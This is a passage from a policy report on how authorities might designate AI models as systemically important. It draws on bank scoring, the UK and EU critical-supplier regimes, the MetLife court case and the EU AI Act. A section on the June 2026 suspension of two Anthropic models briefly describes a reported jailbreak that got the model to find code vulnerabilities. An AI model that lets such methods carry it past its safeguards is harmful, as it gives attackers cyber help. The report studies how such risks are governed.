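After designation, the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly oversee the supplier, according to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026). They oversee only the systemic services the supplier provides to finance. National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* adds that the regulators can gather information, assess the supplier's resilience and make rules specifically for it.

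#### The EU rules

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. The three EU supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets jointly designate technology suppliers under four criteria:

- how badly a large-scale failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, given the number of firms it serves and the value of their assets
- how important those firms are to the financial system
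- how far they rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, whether directly or through subcontractors
- how hard the supplier would be to replace, because there are few alternatives or because moving data and work elsewhere is difficult

Counting assets as well as firms matters for Model A. Its forty banks might hold 5% of the country's banking assets if they are small savings banks, or nearly all if they are the forty largest banks.

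The substitutability criterion matters even more. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most advanced models tends towards natural monopoly, because training is expensive and each further use costs little. They warned of systemic risks if companies throughout the economy came to use one model or a small set. They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier.

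By that analysis, Model A should be easy to replace, because many companies could offer something as good. But if a bank needs three weeks to test another model's fraud scores, it cannot switch to a competitor on the day of an outage. An authority should therefore measure how long replacement takes, as well as how many alternatives are on sale.

#### Who the authorities have designated

The first four UK designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, through their regional companies. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports the five that followed on 17 November: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. The law does not limit the number of designations, but the government expects it to stay small.

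EU authorities named 19 suppliers under DORA in 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reported on 2 December 2026 that the list included no company that only develops AI, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. None of the nine UK companies only develops AI either. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models, but the UK authorities oversee only the services they consider systemic, which may not include their models.

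Officials expect this to change. Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining the regime and would probably meet the criteria in future, though he gave no date. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI company to be on the list "sooner rather than later". Mondaq reports that the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has said that, as financial firms use more AI, the government may need to designate specific AI companies.

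For now, EU supervisors reach AI developers mainly through their customers. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* describes a 31 July 2026 statement by the supervisory authorities on how financial firms should manage the risks of frontier models. The statement puts no new legal duties on developers, but firms must write DORA's requirements into their contracts, including terms on incidents, business continuity and audits. Forty banks could each negotiate good terms with the developer of Model A without knowing that the other thirty-nine would need a replacement on the same day if the model became unavailable.

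A financial authority also sees only one sector. If a tenth of banks, a tenth of hospitals and a tenth of power companies relied on the same model, none of their regulators might consider it critical. This is the best reason to give an AI authority its own test of dependence.

### How supervisors score global banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank supervisors, has a more mechanical method. Each year, supervisors identify global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) using a score that gives equal weight to five categories, including size and connections.

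| Category | Indicators and their share of the total score |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, 20% |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on other countries, 10%; liabilities to other countries, 10% |
| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system, liabilities within it, and securities outstanding, 6.67% each |
| Substitutability | Payments, 6.67%; assets held for clients, 6.67%; underwriting of shares and bonds, 3.33%; trading volume, 3.33% |
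| Complexity | Privately negotiated derivatives, assets without a market price, and securities held for trading or sale, 6.67% each |

For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's figure by the total for all banks in the sample and multiply by 10,000:

indicator score = (bank's amount ÷ sample total) × 10,000

Supervisors assess a sample made up of the 75 largest banks, the previous year's global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) and any others they add. They score each bank on each indicator in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, so a bank with 2% of all payments scores 200 for payments. They then multiply each indicator score by its weight and add up the results.

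A bank that scores at least 130 is a G-SIB. Its score puts it in a bucket that determines how much extra capital it must hold, as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets.

| Score | Extra capital |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

The committee created an empty top bucket to discourage banks from growing into it. National supervisors can also use their judgement to add a bank that scores below 130.

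Suppose a bank's category scores are 200 for size, 300 for cross-border activity, 250 for interconnectedness, 900 for substitutability and 150 for complexity (again, invented figures). Without a cap, the average would be 360, putting the bank in the 2.0% bucket. But the committee caps the substitutability score at 500, so the average is 280 and the bank holds an extra 1.5%. The cap prevents a bank that dominates payments or safekeeping from scoring very highly on that business alone.

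### A score for AI suppliers

An authority could score AI suppliers in the same way, with different indicators. The table covers a market of eight suppliers, each selling one model. "Users" means registered individual users, "business calls" means requests from companies' software, and "critical use" means requests from services such as payments, hospitals and power networks. The last three columns give each model's score in basis points under three sets of weights, with the weights listed in the same order as the indicators.

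| Model | Users | Business calls | Critical use | Equal weights | 60/30/10 | 10/30/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 8% | 40% | 1,667 | 760 | 2,660 |
| B | 45% | 25% | 10% | 2,667 | 3,550 | 1,800 |
| C | 20% | 30% | 20% | 2,333 | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| D | 12% | 15% | 10% | 1,233 | 1,270 | 1,170 |
| E | 8% | 10% | 8% | 867 | 860 | 860 |
| F | 6% | 5% | 6% | 567 | 570 | 570 |
| G | 4% | 4% | 4% | 400 | 400 | 400 |
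| H | 3% | 3% | 2% | 267 | 290 | 240 |

Model A's rank changes between the columns only because the weights change. With equal weights, its score is (200 + 800 + 4,000) ÷ 3, or 1,667, and it ranks third. If users get the most weight, it falls to fifth, behind Model E, which isn't particularly important to anyone. If critical use gets the most weight, it ranks first.

The Basel Committee's equal weights are a compromise, and an AI authority would have no better theory for choosing weights. Giving critical use the most weight suits an authority concerned about outages. User numbers matter more if the danger is that a model will manipulate people in individual conversations. An authority concerned about both should not add the figures, because a low share of users can then offset a high share of critical use. It could instead set a separate trigger for each indicator. If each trigger were 25%,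 for example, Model A would qualify through critical use, Model B through users and business calls, and Model C through business calls.

Copying the banks' cap would also be a mistake, because it would understate Model A's share of critical use, the one thing that makes the model important. If the authority counted no more than 20% of critical use, Model A's score under equal weights would fall from 1,667 to 1,000.

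The authority also could not respond to a high score as bank regulators do, by requiring more capital. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent of bank capital. Capital covers a bank's losses, but a developer whose servers are down cannot use money to answer a payment query.

### Why a cutoff of 130 would not work

Shares of a market always add up to 10,000 basis points, so the average score depends on the number of companies in the sample. With 75 banks the average is 133, so the cutoff of 130 selects banks of roughly average importance or more. Because a few very large banks account for much of the total, only about thirty usually qualify.

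With eight AI suppliers, the average score is 10,000 ÷ 8, or 1,250. A supplier with only 1.3% of every indicator would reach the cutoff of 130. All eight models in the table are above it, whichever weights the authority uses, so the authority would designate the whole market without distinguishing between the models.

Raising the cutoff to the average helps only a little. Models A, B and C would qualify under equal weights, but Model D, at 1,233, would miss by 17 points. Under the weights that favour users, D would qualify and A would not. The Basel Committee set its original cutoff based on how banks' scores clustered, but eight scores may not form convincing clusters. Under equal weights, the widest gap in the upper half of the table is between Models C and A, and a cutoff there would exclude A.

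A more serious problem is that market shares do not measure how much the market matters. Suppose Model A handles 40% of the payment screening that banks do with AI. If banks used AI to screen only 2% of payments, an outage of Model A would affect 0.8% of all payments. If they used AI to screen 90%, an outage would affect 36%. Model A's score would be the same in both cases. Some model would also always score above average, even if nobody depended on AI for anything important.

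Banking supervisors can accept this because they already know that the collapse of one of the world's largest banks would be serious. An AI authority has yet to establish, for each use of AI, whether a failure would be serious. It should therefore measure what proportion of the whole critical service would stop, not only what proportion of the part that uses AI.

The authority could also allow for replacements. UK regulators already require banks to set an impact tolerance, the longest disruption to an important service that they can accept. Suppose the forty banks can manage without fraud screening for four hours. If twenty-five have a tested backup that takes an hour to start, only the other fifteen would count as dependent on Model A. The authority would also need to check that the backups could all work at once, since the twenty-five banks might have chosen the same rival.

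### Tests based on revenue and computing capacity

Two American proposals use the vocabulary of systemic importance but measure neither dependence nor the number of users.

#### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders has drafted a U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, that would tax "systemically important AI activity". It would apply to a corporation or partnership that meets both of these conditions:

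- It carries on at least one AI business covered by the bill, in any tax year that begins after 31 December 2025.
- Its gross receipts from those businesses exceed $200 million for the calendar year in which that tax year begins, or for the tax year itself if the company chooses.

A business is covered if its activities relate to AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. The Treasury Secretary would adjust that figure every year to allow for more efficient training. Companies under common control would count as one business in the calculation of receipts.

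A covered company would have to pay the tax in new shares, issuing enough to give the government half of its equity. A public fund would hold that stake. The company would also have to separate its AI business from any other business within 90 days.

Under the test, a chipmaker or robot manufacturer with $201 million in covered receipts would be "systemically important", even if its customers could easily buy from someone else. But selling Model A would not count as an AI service, even though its developer has revenue of $600 million, because the developer trained it with only 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The developer might still qualify because it runs Model A in data centres, depending on how courts interpret "activities related to". Courts would soon have to decide, because half a company's equity would be at stake.

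This test may suit a tax meant to share the wealth that AI produces, which is the bill's stated purpose. It would be a poor way to choose which models need safety requirements or protection against outages, because receipts do not show whether users could do without the product.

#### Jensen's proposal

Greg Jensen is managing chief investment officer at Bridgewater Associates, a large hedge fund manager that uses AI in its investing. In a September 2026 interview with *The Information*, a technology publication, he argued that the largest holders of AI computing power should be regulated like systemically important banks, according to Bridgewater's *Greg Jensen* page. Secondhand accounts put his threshold at 5% of AI computing capacity, but Bridgewater's summary of the interview gives no percentage, so the figure is unconfirmed.

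Computing capacity, unlike training compute, is a stock of chips that a company can use to train a new model, serve millions of customers or run many agents internally. A designation test based on capacity could therefore cover a company before it released anything, and could also cover agents used only in internal tests, like those in the Hugging Face incident.

A 5% trigger would also keep the list short, since no more than twenty companies can each hold 5% of the total. Regulators would have to decide whether to count chips, operations per second or electrical power, and whether to attribute rented capacity to the chips' owner or to the company renting them. If they attribute it to the owner, the list might consist largely of cloud companies, including some already under DORA and the UK regime.

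Model A would be far below the capacity test's trigger. Its developer could have trained it in about a month on 5,000 rented H100 chips running at half their peak speed. If the world had ten million such chips (an invented total), that would be 0.05% of capacity. Running Model A for forty banks might need even fewer chips. The capacity test should be used alongside compute and capability tests. It is useful for finding companies able to do something dangerous on a large scale, but it cannot identify a small supplier that many banks depend on.

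### Finding out who depends on a model

Authorities mostly lack the information they need to apply the tests based on users and critical services. Some of it is in company records, some is scattered among several companies, and nobody has collected the rest.

#### Private usage data

Developers know how many requests they receive and from which accounts, but they have commercial reasons not to publish this. Vipra and Korinek had to estimate the market shares of leading chatbots from visits to their websites in July 2023. For Microsoft's Bing chatbot, they used the growth in traffic to the whole search engine. Website visits don't include requests made by a bank's software, so this method would miss the business use that matters most here.

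Scores based on market shares need data from every supplier. If Model B's developer refused to report and the authority left it out, Model D's score under equal weights would rise from 1,233 to 1,764, taking it from just below the average to well above the new average of 1,429 for the remaining seven suppliers. Measuring the proportion of a country's payments that depend on each model would avoid this problem, because a missing supplier would not change the total.

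Developers also cannot supply all the information the authority needs. Model A's developer can see that a bank sent ten million requests but may not know whether the bank is screening payments or sorting old emails. Only the bank can say which it is doing and how long it could manage without the model.

#### Intermediaries

Suppose twelve of the forty banks buy Model A directly and the other twenty-eight get it inside products from two fraud-software companies. The authority would not find all forty from the developer's customer list, which has only fourteen names: the twelve banks and the two software companies. A survey that asked banks to name their AI suppliers might also find only the twelve direct customers, because the other banks would name the software companies.

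DORA offers the best existing solution. Financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, which also lists important subcontractors, and report it to their supervisors. The EU authorities can then combine the registers to find suppliers that many firms rely on indirectly. An AI authority could require operators of other critical services to keep similar registers that name the model as well as the company that sold it. Software companies would have to tell their customers which model they use and when they change it, or the registers would soon be out of date.

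The Sanders bill would collect purchase data for tax purposes. A business whose yearly purchases of AI services, computing infrastructure, data centres or robotics exceeded a threshold would have to report the total and name the seller. The threshold is the tax code's limit for certain small businesses, currently around $30 million. If each of the forty banks paid $3 million a year for fraud screening, none would have to report it. Spending is also a poor guide to dependence, because a cheap model can perform a step that an entire payment system depends on.

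#### Open-weight models

Nobody can reliably count the users of an open-weight model. One company might download it once and run it on a thousand servers, while another downloads it a hundred times for testing. Others may modify it and release it under a new name. None of these users has to register with the developer, so even a widely used model might have no registered business users under Annex XIII.

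This matters less for outages than for other failures, because a bank with its own copy does not need the developer to keep it running. But a flaw in the original model could still cause many copies to fail together, and the developer could not repair them. The authority needs to know which critical services use the model so that it can warn them. Registers kept by those services would provide this information even if the developer did not know who its users were.

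#### Reach before and after release

A new model has no users, so an authority that relied on reach could not designate it before release. That delay would be unacceptable for dangerous capabilities. The delay matters less for outages, because a model cannot cause one until people rely on it, and banks usually take time to test a supplier before trusting it with payments.

A yearly count like the one for G-SIBs would be too slow if the share of banks using a model rose from 5% to 40% between two counts. By the time an authority has collected the year's figures, banks may have built their systems around the model, and the developer may have little reason to accept stricter terms. Operators of critical services could instead tell the authority before they start relying on a model for an essential function.

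A developer's duties should carry over when it updates a model. If the developer replaces Model A with a successor at the same internet address, all forty banks may start using the new version on its first day. An authority that counted users separately for each version would have to start again from zero, even though the banks' dependence had not changed. The authority should therefore attach the duties to the service that the banks use, so that they apply to each new model behind it. The UK's rules for critical third parties are similar, in that the Treasury designates the supplier and the regulators then oversee its systemic services.

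## Making, contesting and ending a designation

After choosing its criteria, an authority has to apply them to a particular model, and the developer may contest the result. The EU AI Act sets out a procedure for this, mostly in Article 52. The closest American precedent is in finance, where the Financial Stability Oversight Council designated four companies and then lost in court to one of them. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models within hours, without using a designation procedure.

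### The EU procedure

#### Notification

Under the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model having high-impact capabilities, or of it becoming known that the model will have them. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that developers can know this early because they plan their compute in advance.

Suppose a developer approves a plan on 1 March to train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, starting on 1 April (invented figures). With ten thousand H100 chips at half their peak speed, the run would pass 10^25 FLOP on about 24 April. But the developer has known since 1 March that this will happen, so its notification is probably due by 15 March, before training begins.

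The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which is having high-impact capabilities. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it does. A developer that matched the most advanced models with less compute would therefore also have to notify the Commission, though it could easily claim not to have known how its model compared. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission may designate the model when it finds out.

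#### Arguing that a model is an exception

The developer of a model that meets the condition may argue that, exceptionally, the model presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer must prove this. If it can't, the Commission must reject the argument, and the model stays in the category.

Under Article 52, the developer presents these arguments "with its notification". In the example above, it would do so in March, although it will not finish the model until May. It could offer forecasts and results from smaller models, but no benchmark results for the model itself. The article also sets no deadline for the Commission to reply, and the duties apply in the meantime. A better rule would keep the early notification but let the developer submit its evidence after training, and would give the Commission a fixed period to answer.

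#### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII. It can do this on its own initiative or after the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it, issues a "qualified alert" under Article 90. The Commission does not have to designate the model if it receives an alert.

An alert would suit the earlier example of a hacking model that only thirty security researchers can use. Its training compute might be below the threshold and it would have few users, so neither figure would give officials a reason to examine it. An expert who had seen it break into a well-protected system could explain why it mattered.

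Under the recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, the Commission should assess the criteria as a whole, so it can designate an unusual model that fails most of them. But because there is no formula, it would have to defend the decision in court largely on its written reasons.

#### The published list

The Commission must ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Other companies need the list to know whether modifying a model could make them subject to the systemic-risk duties. The Commission's page on Article 52 names no models, so the official list is the place to check whether the Commission has designated one.

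#### Reassessment and appeal

A developer can ask the Commission to reassess a designation under Annex XIII once six months have passed. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but may decline to reassess. If it does reassess and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

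Article 52 gives this right only to developers whose models the Commission designated under Annex XIII, not to those whose models entered the category through their compute or were designated because the developer failed to notify. This is a serious gap, because a model's training compute never falls. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could be far behind the frontier three years later and still have no express way out of the category.

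A complaint that the original decision was wrong also does not count as a new reason. The developer would have to take that complaint to court. The EU treaties let a company ask the EU's courts to annul a decision addressed to it, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles the company to a hearing and to reasons for the decision.

The Commission has been drafting more detailed rules for some AI Act proceedings. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft that covers model evaluations under Article 92, including how the Commission selects independent experts, and safeguards for developers in proceedings on fines under Article 101. Similar rules for designation would be useful, because designation brings the heavier duties into force.

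### The US Financial Stability Oversight Council

Congress created the Council after the 2008 financial crisis. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its members include the heads of the Federal Reserve and other financial regulators. It can place a financial company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress, or the nature of its activities, could threaten US financial stability. According to FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), at least two-thirds of the serving voting members, including the chair, must vote for this, which means seven votes when ten are serving.

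The Council could not simply apply this power to AI developers. A company is eligible only if at least 85% of its revenue comes from financial activities or at least 85% of its assets relate to them. A developer that earns most of its money by selling AI would probably fail both tests, even if every large bank depended on its model.

The Council designated four companies: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential Financial and MetLife. Only the insurer MetLife sued, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

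#### Why MetLife won

The Council screened companies in two internal stages before telling any of them. On 16 July 2013 it notified MetLife that the company had reached the third stage, an in-depth evaluation. Over the next fourteen months, MetLife's representatives met the Council's staff twelve times, and the company submitted more than 21,000 pages. The Council proposed designating MetLife in September 2014, held a hearing in November and on 18 December voted 9–1 to do so.

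In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), district judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded MetLife's designation. US law allowed her to do this only if the Council's decision was "arbitrary and capricious". Under that standard, a judge may not replace an agency's judgement with her own, but she can check that the agency considered the relevant factors and explained its decision.

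Collyer found that the Council had departed from its own 2012 guidance, which sorted the factors in the law into six categories. Three of them (size, interconnectedness and substitutability) were meant to show how far a company's distress could spread. The other three (borrowing, access to cash and existing regulation) were meant to show how vulnerable the company was to distress. When the Council assessed MetLife, it dropped the question of vulnerability. It also dropped its definition of a threat to financial stability, which required harm severe enough to inflict significant damage on the broader economy. An agency may change its interpretation if it explains why, but the Council insisted that it had changed nothing.

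Collyer also ruled that the Council had acted unreasonably by counting the benefits of designation while refusing to consider the costs to MetLife. The Federal Reserve had not yet written the special rules for designated insurers, so those costs would have been hard to estimate. She relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision that faulted the Environmental Protection Agency for ignoring costs.

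MetLife won, but Collyer rejected its argument that it was ineligible for designation because more than 30% of its assets and 25% of its revenue were outside the United States. She also did not find that its collapse would be harmless. Courthouse News reported that Treasury Secretary Jack Lew objected strongly to the ruling, stressing how large and interconnected the company was. He may have been right about the danger, but the Council had not shown it by the method it had promised to use.

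The government appealed, then joined MetLife in asking the court to dismiss the case. The court did so in January 2018, so no higher court decided whether the Council had to consider costs. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell records that the Council itself removed the three remaining designations: GE Capital's in June 2016, AIG's in September 2017 and Prudential's in October 2018.

#### Changes of guidance in 2019, 2023 and 2026

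The Council has rewritten its approach twice since the ruling and has proposed to do so again.

| | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance and framework | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to regulate risky activities before designating a company | Yes | No | Yes |
| Designate only if the benefits justify the costs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assess how likely the company is to fall into distress | Yes | No | Yes |
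| What counts as a threat | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the economy |

Davis Polk (2023), a law firm, said the 2023 guidance reversed key parts of changes made under the Trump administration. The 2026 proposal would largely restore those changes. Sullivan & Cromwell links the proposed cost-benefit test to both the MetLife ruling and the 2019 guidance. The Council was still working on the final text in July, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), an account of the Council's September meeting, mentions votes on a budget and on minutes but none on the guidance.

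The proposal would also give companies a chance to avoid designation. After a preliminary evaluation, the Council would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take, and would generally expect them to deal with a material risk within 180 days. An AI authority should do the same. For example, if forty banks had no replacement for Model A, the authority could ask the developer to guarantee six months' notice of withdrawal and help the banks test a backup, then designate the model only if the problem remained.

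The cost-benefit test is harder to copy. Suppose that designating a model would cost $200 million a year and is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost $500 billion (both figures are invented). If designation lowered the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points, its benefit would be $500 million a year. If it lowered the chance by 0.02 points, the benefit would be $100 million, which is less than the cost, so the authority should not designate the model. No data on AI disasters could show which estimate is right. The Council's proposal allows for ranges and for benefits that nobody can quantify, and an AI authority would need to rely on both. Otherwise the costs would nearly always outweigh the benefits, because costs are much easier to count.

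When the rules are repeatedly reversed, companies can't tell which ones they will face after the next election, and officials have to learn new ones in the middle of long investigations. Congress could have prevented some of this by defining a threat to financial stability in the statute. An AI law should define its central test in the statute and leave benchmarks and numerical thresholds to regulations that officials can update.

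### What a defensible decision needs

An authority should publish its criteria before it applies them and follow them as written. If it has announced that a score of 50 on a hacking test leads to designation, it can't designate a model that scored 46. It may have a good reason to lower the threshold, such as an attack by a model that scored 45, but it would have to announce the change and apply it to every developer.

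The evidence for a designation has to be specific enough for the developer to check. For a capability test, this means recording the model version, the harness and the scoring rule. The developer should see the results and have a chance to respond. If publishing a working attack would be dangerous, the authority could show it to independent experts with security clearance, including one chosen by the developer.

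The decision then has to connect the evidence to a harm. If forty banks use Model A, for example, the authority would still have to explain why losing the model would stop payments, for how long, and why the banks could not switch to something else. The Council's 2026 proposal drops "destabilizing activities" from its list of vulnerabilities partly because the term relied on circular reasoning. A finding that a model poses systemic risk because it is among the most advanced would also be circular.

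MetLife's case is also a reason to write the safety requirements before designating anyone, because an authority can't estimate the cost of duties that don't yet exist. The estimate should include costs to users, since restricting a model that hospitals rely on could itself cause harm.

The decision to designate a model should state what would end the designation, such as a fall in the number of critical services that depend on the model, or the model's repeated failure on an updated hacking test. The authority should review each designation on a fixed date even if the developer never asks, because the staff who supervise an obsolete model could instead be examining a dangerous new one.

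Designation takes time. MetLife waited seventeen months between the Council's first notice and its final vote, whereas OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. An AI authority would therefore need the power to impose temporary restrictions on weaker evidence. It would give brief written reasons, and the developer would have quick access to a judge. The restrictions would lapse after, for instance, thirty days unless the authority confirmed them through the full procedure.

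### The restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government acted much faster against Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026. The directive ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

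Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed it came in a letter from the Commerce Department. Export controls usually limit what companies may send abroad, but US rules can also treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for all its customers, including Americans. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown at 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could switch to an older one. But a company that had built a product around Fable 5 had no time to test whether the older model would work. Anthropic wrote that it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

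#### The disputed evidence

The letter did not detail the security concern. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, attributes the order to Amazon reportedly telling the administration about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. RANE says the jailbreak gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security, and that the White House was worried about China's access to the model.

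Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It understood the concern to be a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the method found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic maintained that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also pointed out that the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release.

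On the public record, Anthropic's argument that the order was disproportionate is stronger than the government's case for the order. Anthropic's account is specific enough for an independent expert to check, while the government gave the company only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. However, Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have had evidence it did not share. The jailbreak exposed only minor flaws in one demonstration, but it might still find serious ones.

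The choice of instrument made the order broader than its apparent purpose required. Blocking foreign users made some sense if officials were worried about China, but a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal. A developer that doesn't check its customers' nationality also can't block only foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they now need controls to establish users' nationality. An order aimed at the jailbreak could instead have required Anthropic to block the technique, suspend certain cyber functions or monitor users more closely.

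#### The missing procedure

Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to stop unsafe releases, but argued that they should do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that if a narrow jailbreak were grounds for recalling a model, developers could release almost nothing, because no safeguard in use today resists every jailbreak.

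The directive, as Anthropic described it, had almost none of the features that a court required of the Council in MetLife's case. Anthropic received no published criteria or written evidence. Its statement mentions no hearing, end date or test that the company could pass to get the directive lifted. Anthropic wrote only that it believed the directive was a misunderstanding and that it was working to restore access.

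Fable returned to the market in some form within three months. Anthropic released an updated version, Fable 5.1, on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (September 2026). The release does not show when the government lifted the June directive or on what conditions.

A sudden order of this kind can cause the harm that designation is meant to prevent. If the forty banks had been screening payments with Fable 5, they would have lost it on a Friday night with no tested fallback. A temporary power for AI emergencies should therefore require officials to ask who depends on a model and consider narrower restrictions before ordering it switched off.

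### Model A under EU and Californian law

Suppose Model A's developer trained it with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and has annual revenue of $300 million. The model has 12,000 registered business users in the EU, including the forty banks. These invented figures replace the ones in earlier examples. As before, Model A trails the best models on every test of dangerous ability.

| Fact about Model A | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
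|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^24 FLOP | Below 10^25, so no presumption of high-impact capabilities | Below 10^26, so the law does not cover the developer |
| 12,000 EU business users | Above 10,000, so the Commission presumes a high impact on the market | No effect |
| Revenue of $300 million | No effect | Below $500 million, but this matters only for developers above the compute threshold |

California would take no action, because Model A used only 6% of the compute that would make its developer a frontier developer. The result would be the same even if the company had revenue of $5 billion. Only the legislature could extend the law to cover Model A.

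EU law would not classify Model A automatically either. Its developer would have no duty to notify the Commission, because the model is below the compute threshold and does not match the most advanced models in practice. The developer would have only the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, which the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page lists as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

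The Commission could still open a case on its own initiative. It would have to weigh the 12,000 business users against the other criteria in Annex XIII, most of which favour the developer, and it would still lack a benchmark for an "equivalent" impact. The Commission would most likely not designate Model A.

If the Commission did want to designate the model, the forty banks' reliance on it would be better evidence than the user count. The Commission could show how many payments the banks handle, how long they can operate without fraud screening and how many have a tested backup. Even then, the developer would have a good chance of persuading a court that an outage falls outside the Act's definition of systemic risk.

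Suppose the Commission designated Model A anyway on 1 March 2027. The developer could ask for reassessment from 1 September. If the model's EU business users had fallen to 9,000 by then, the presumption of high market impact would no longer apply, and this would be a new reason for the Commission to consider. But if the same forty banks were still using the model without backups, the Commission would have good grounds to keep the designation. If all forty had backups, that would be a much stronger reason to end the designation than the fall in users.

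Enough further training would also take Model A past the EU threshold, even if the Commission decided nothing and the banks' dependence on the model did not change.

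## What the common safety requirements would contain

Designation matters only because of the duties it brings. Five texts describe what the developer of a powerful model should do: the EU AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, a draft US federal law called the Great American AI Act, and an accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. They mostly deal with dangerous capabilities and contain almost nothing that would help forty banks if Model A suddenly became unavailable.

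### What the main texts require

*Article 55* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from intruders. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, details these duties in its chapter on safety and security. Developers may follow the Code or show the European Commission that they comply in another adequate way.

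SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

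New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended act closely tracks California's law, with a few important differences. One is that New York's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and puts its heaviest duties on large developers (Davis Polk, 2026).

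Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that it would require developers to publish a framework, undergo a form of third-party audit and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the sponsors have since introduced a bill containing the provisions on audits and transparency reports.

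Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: technical controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

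| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Draft Great American AI Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
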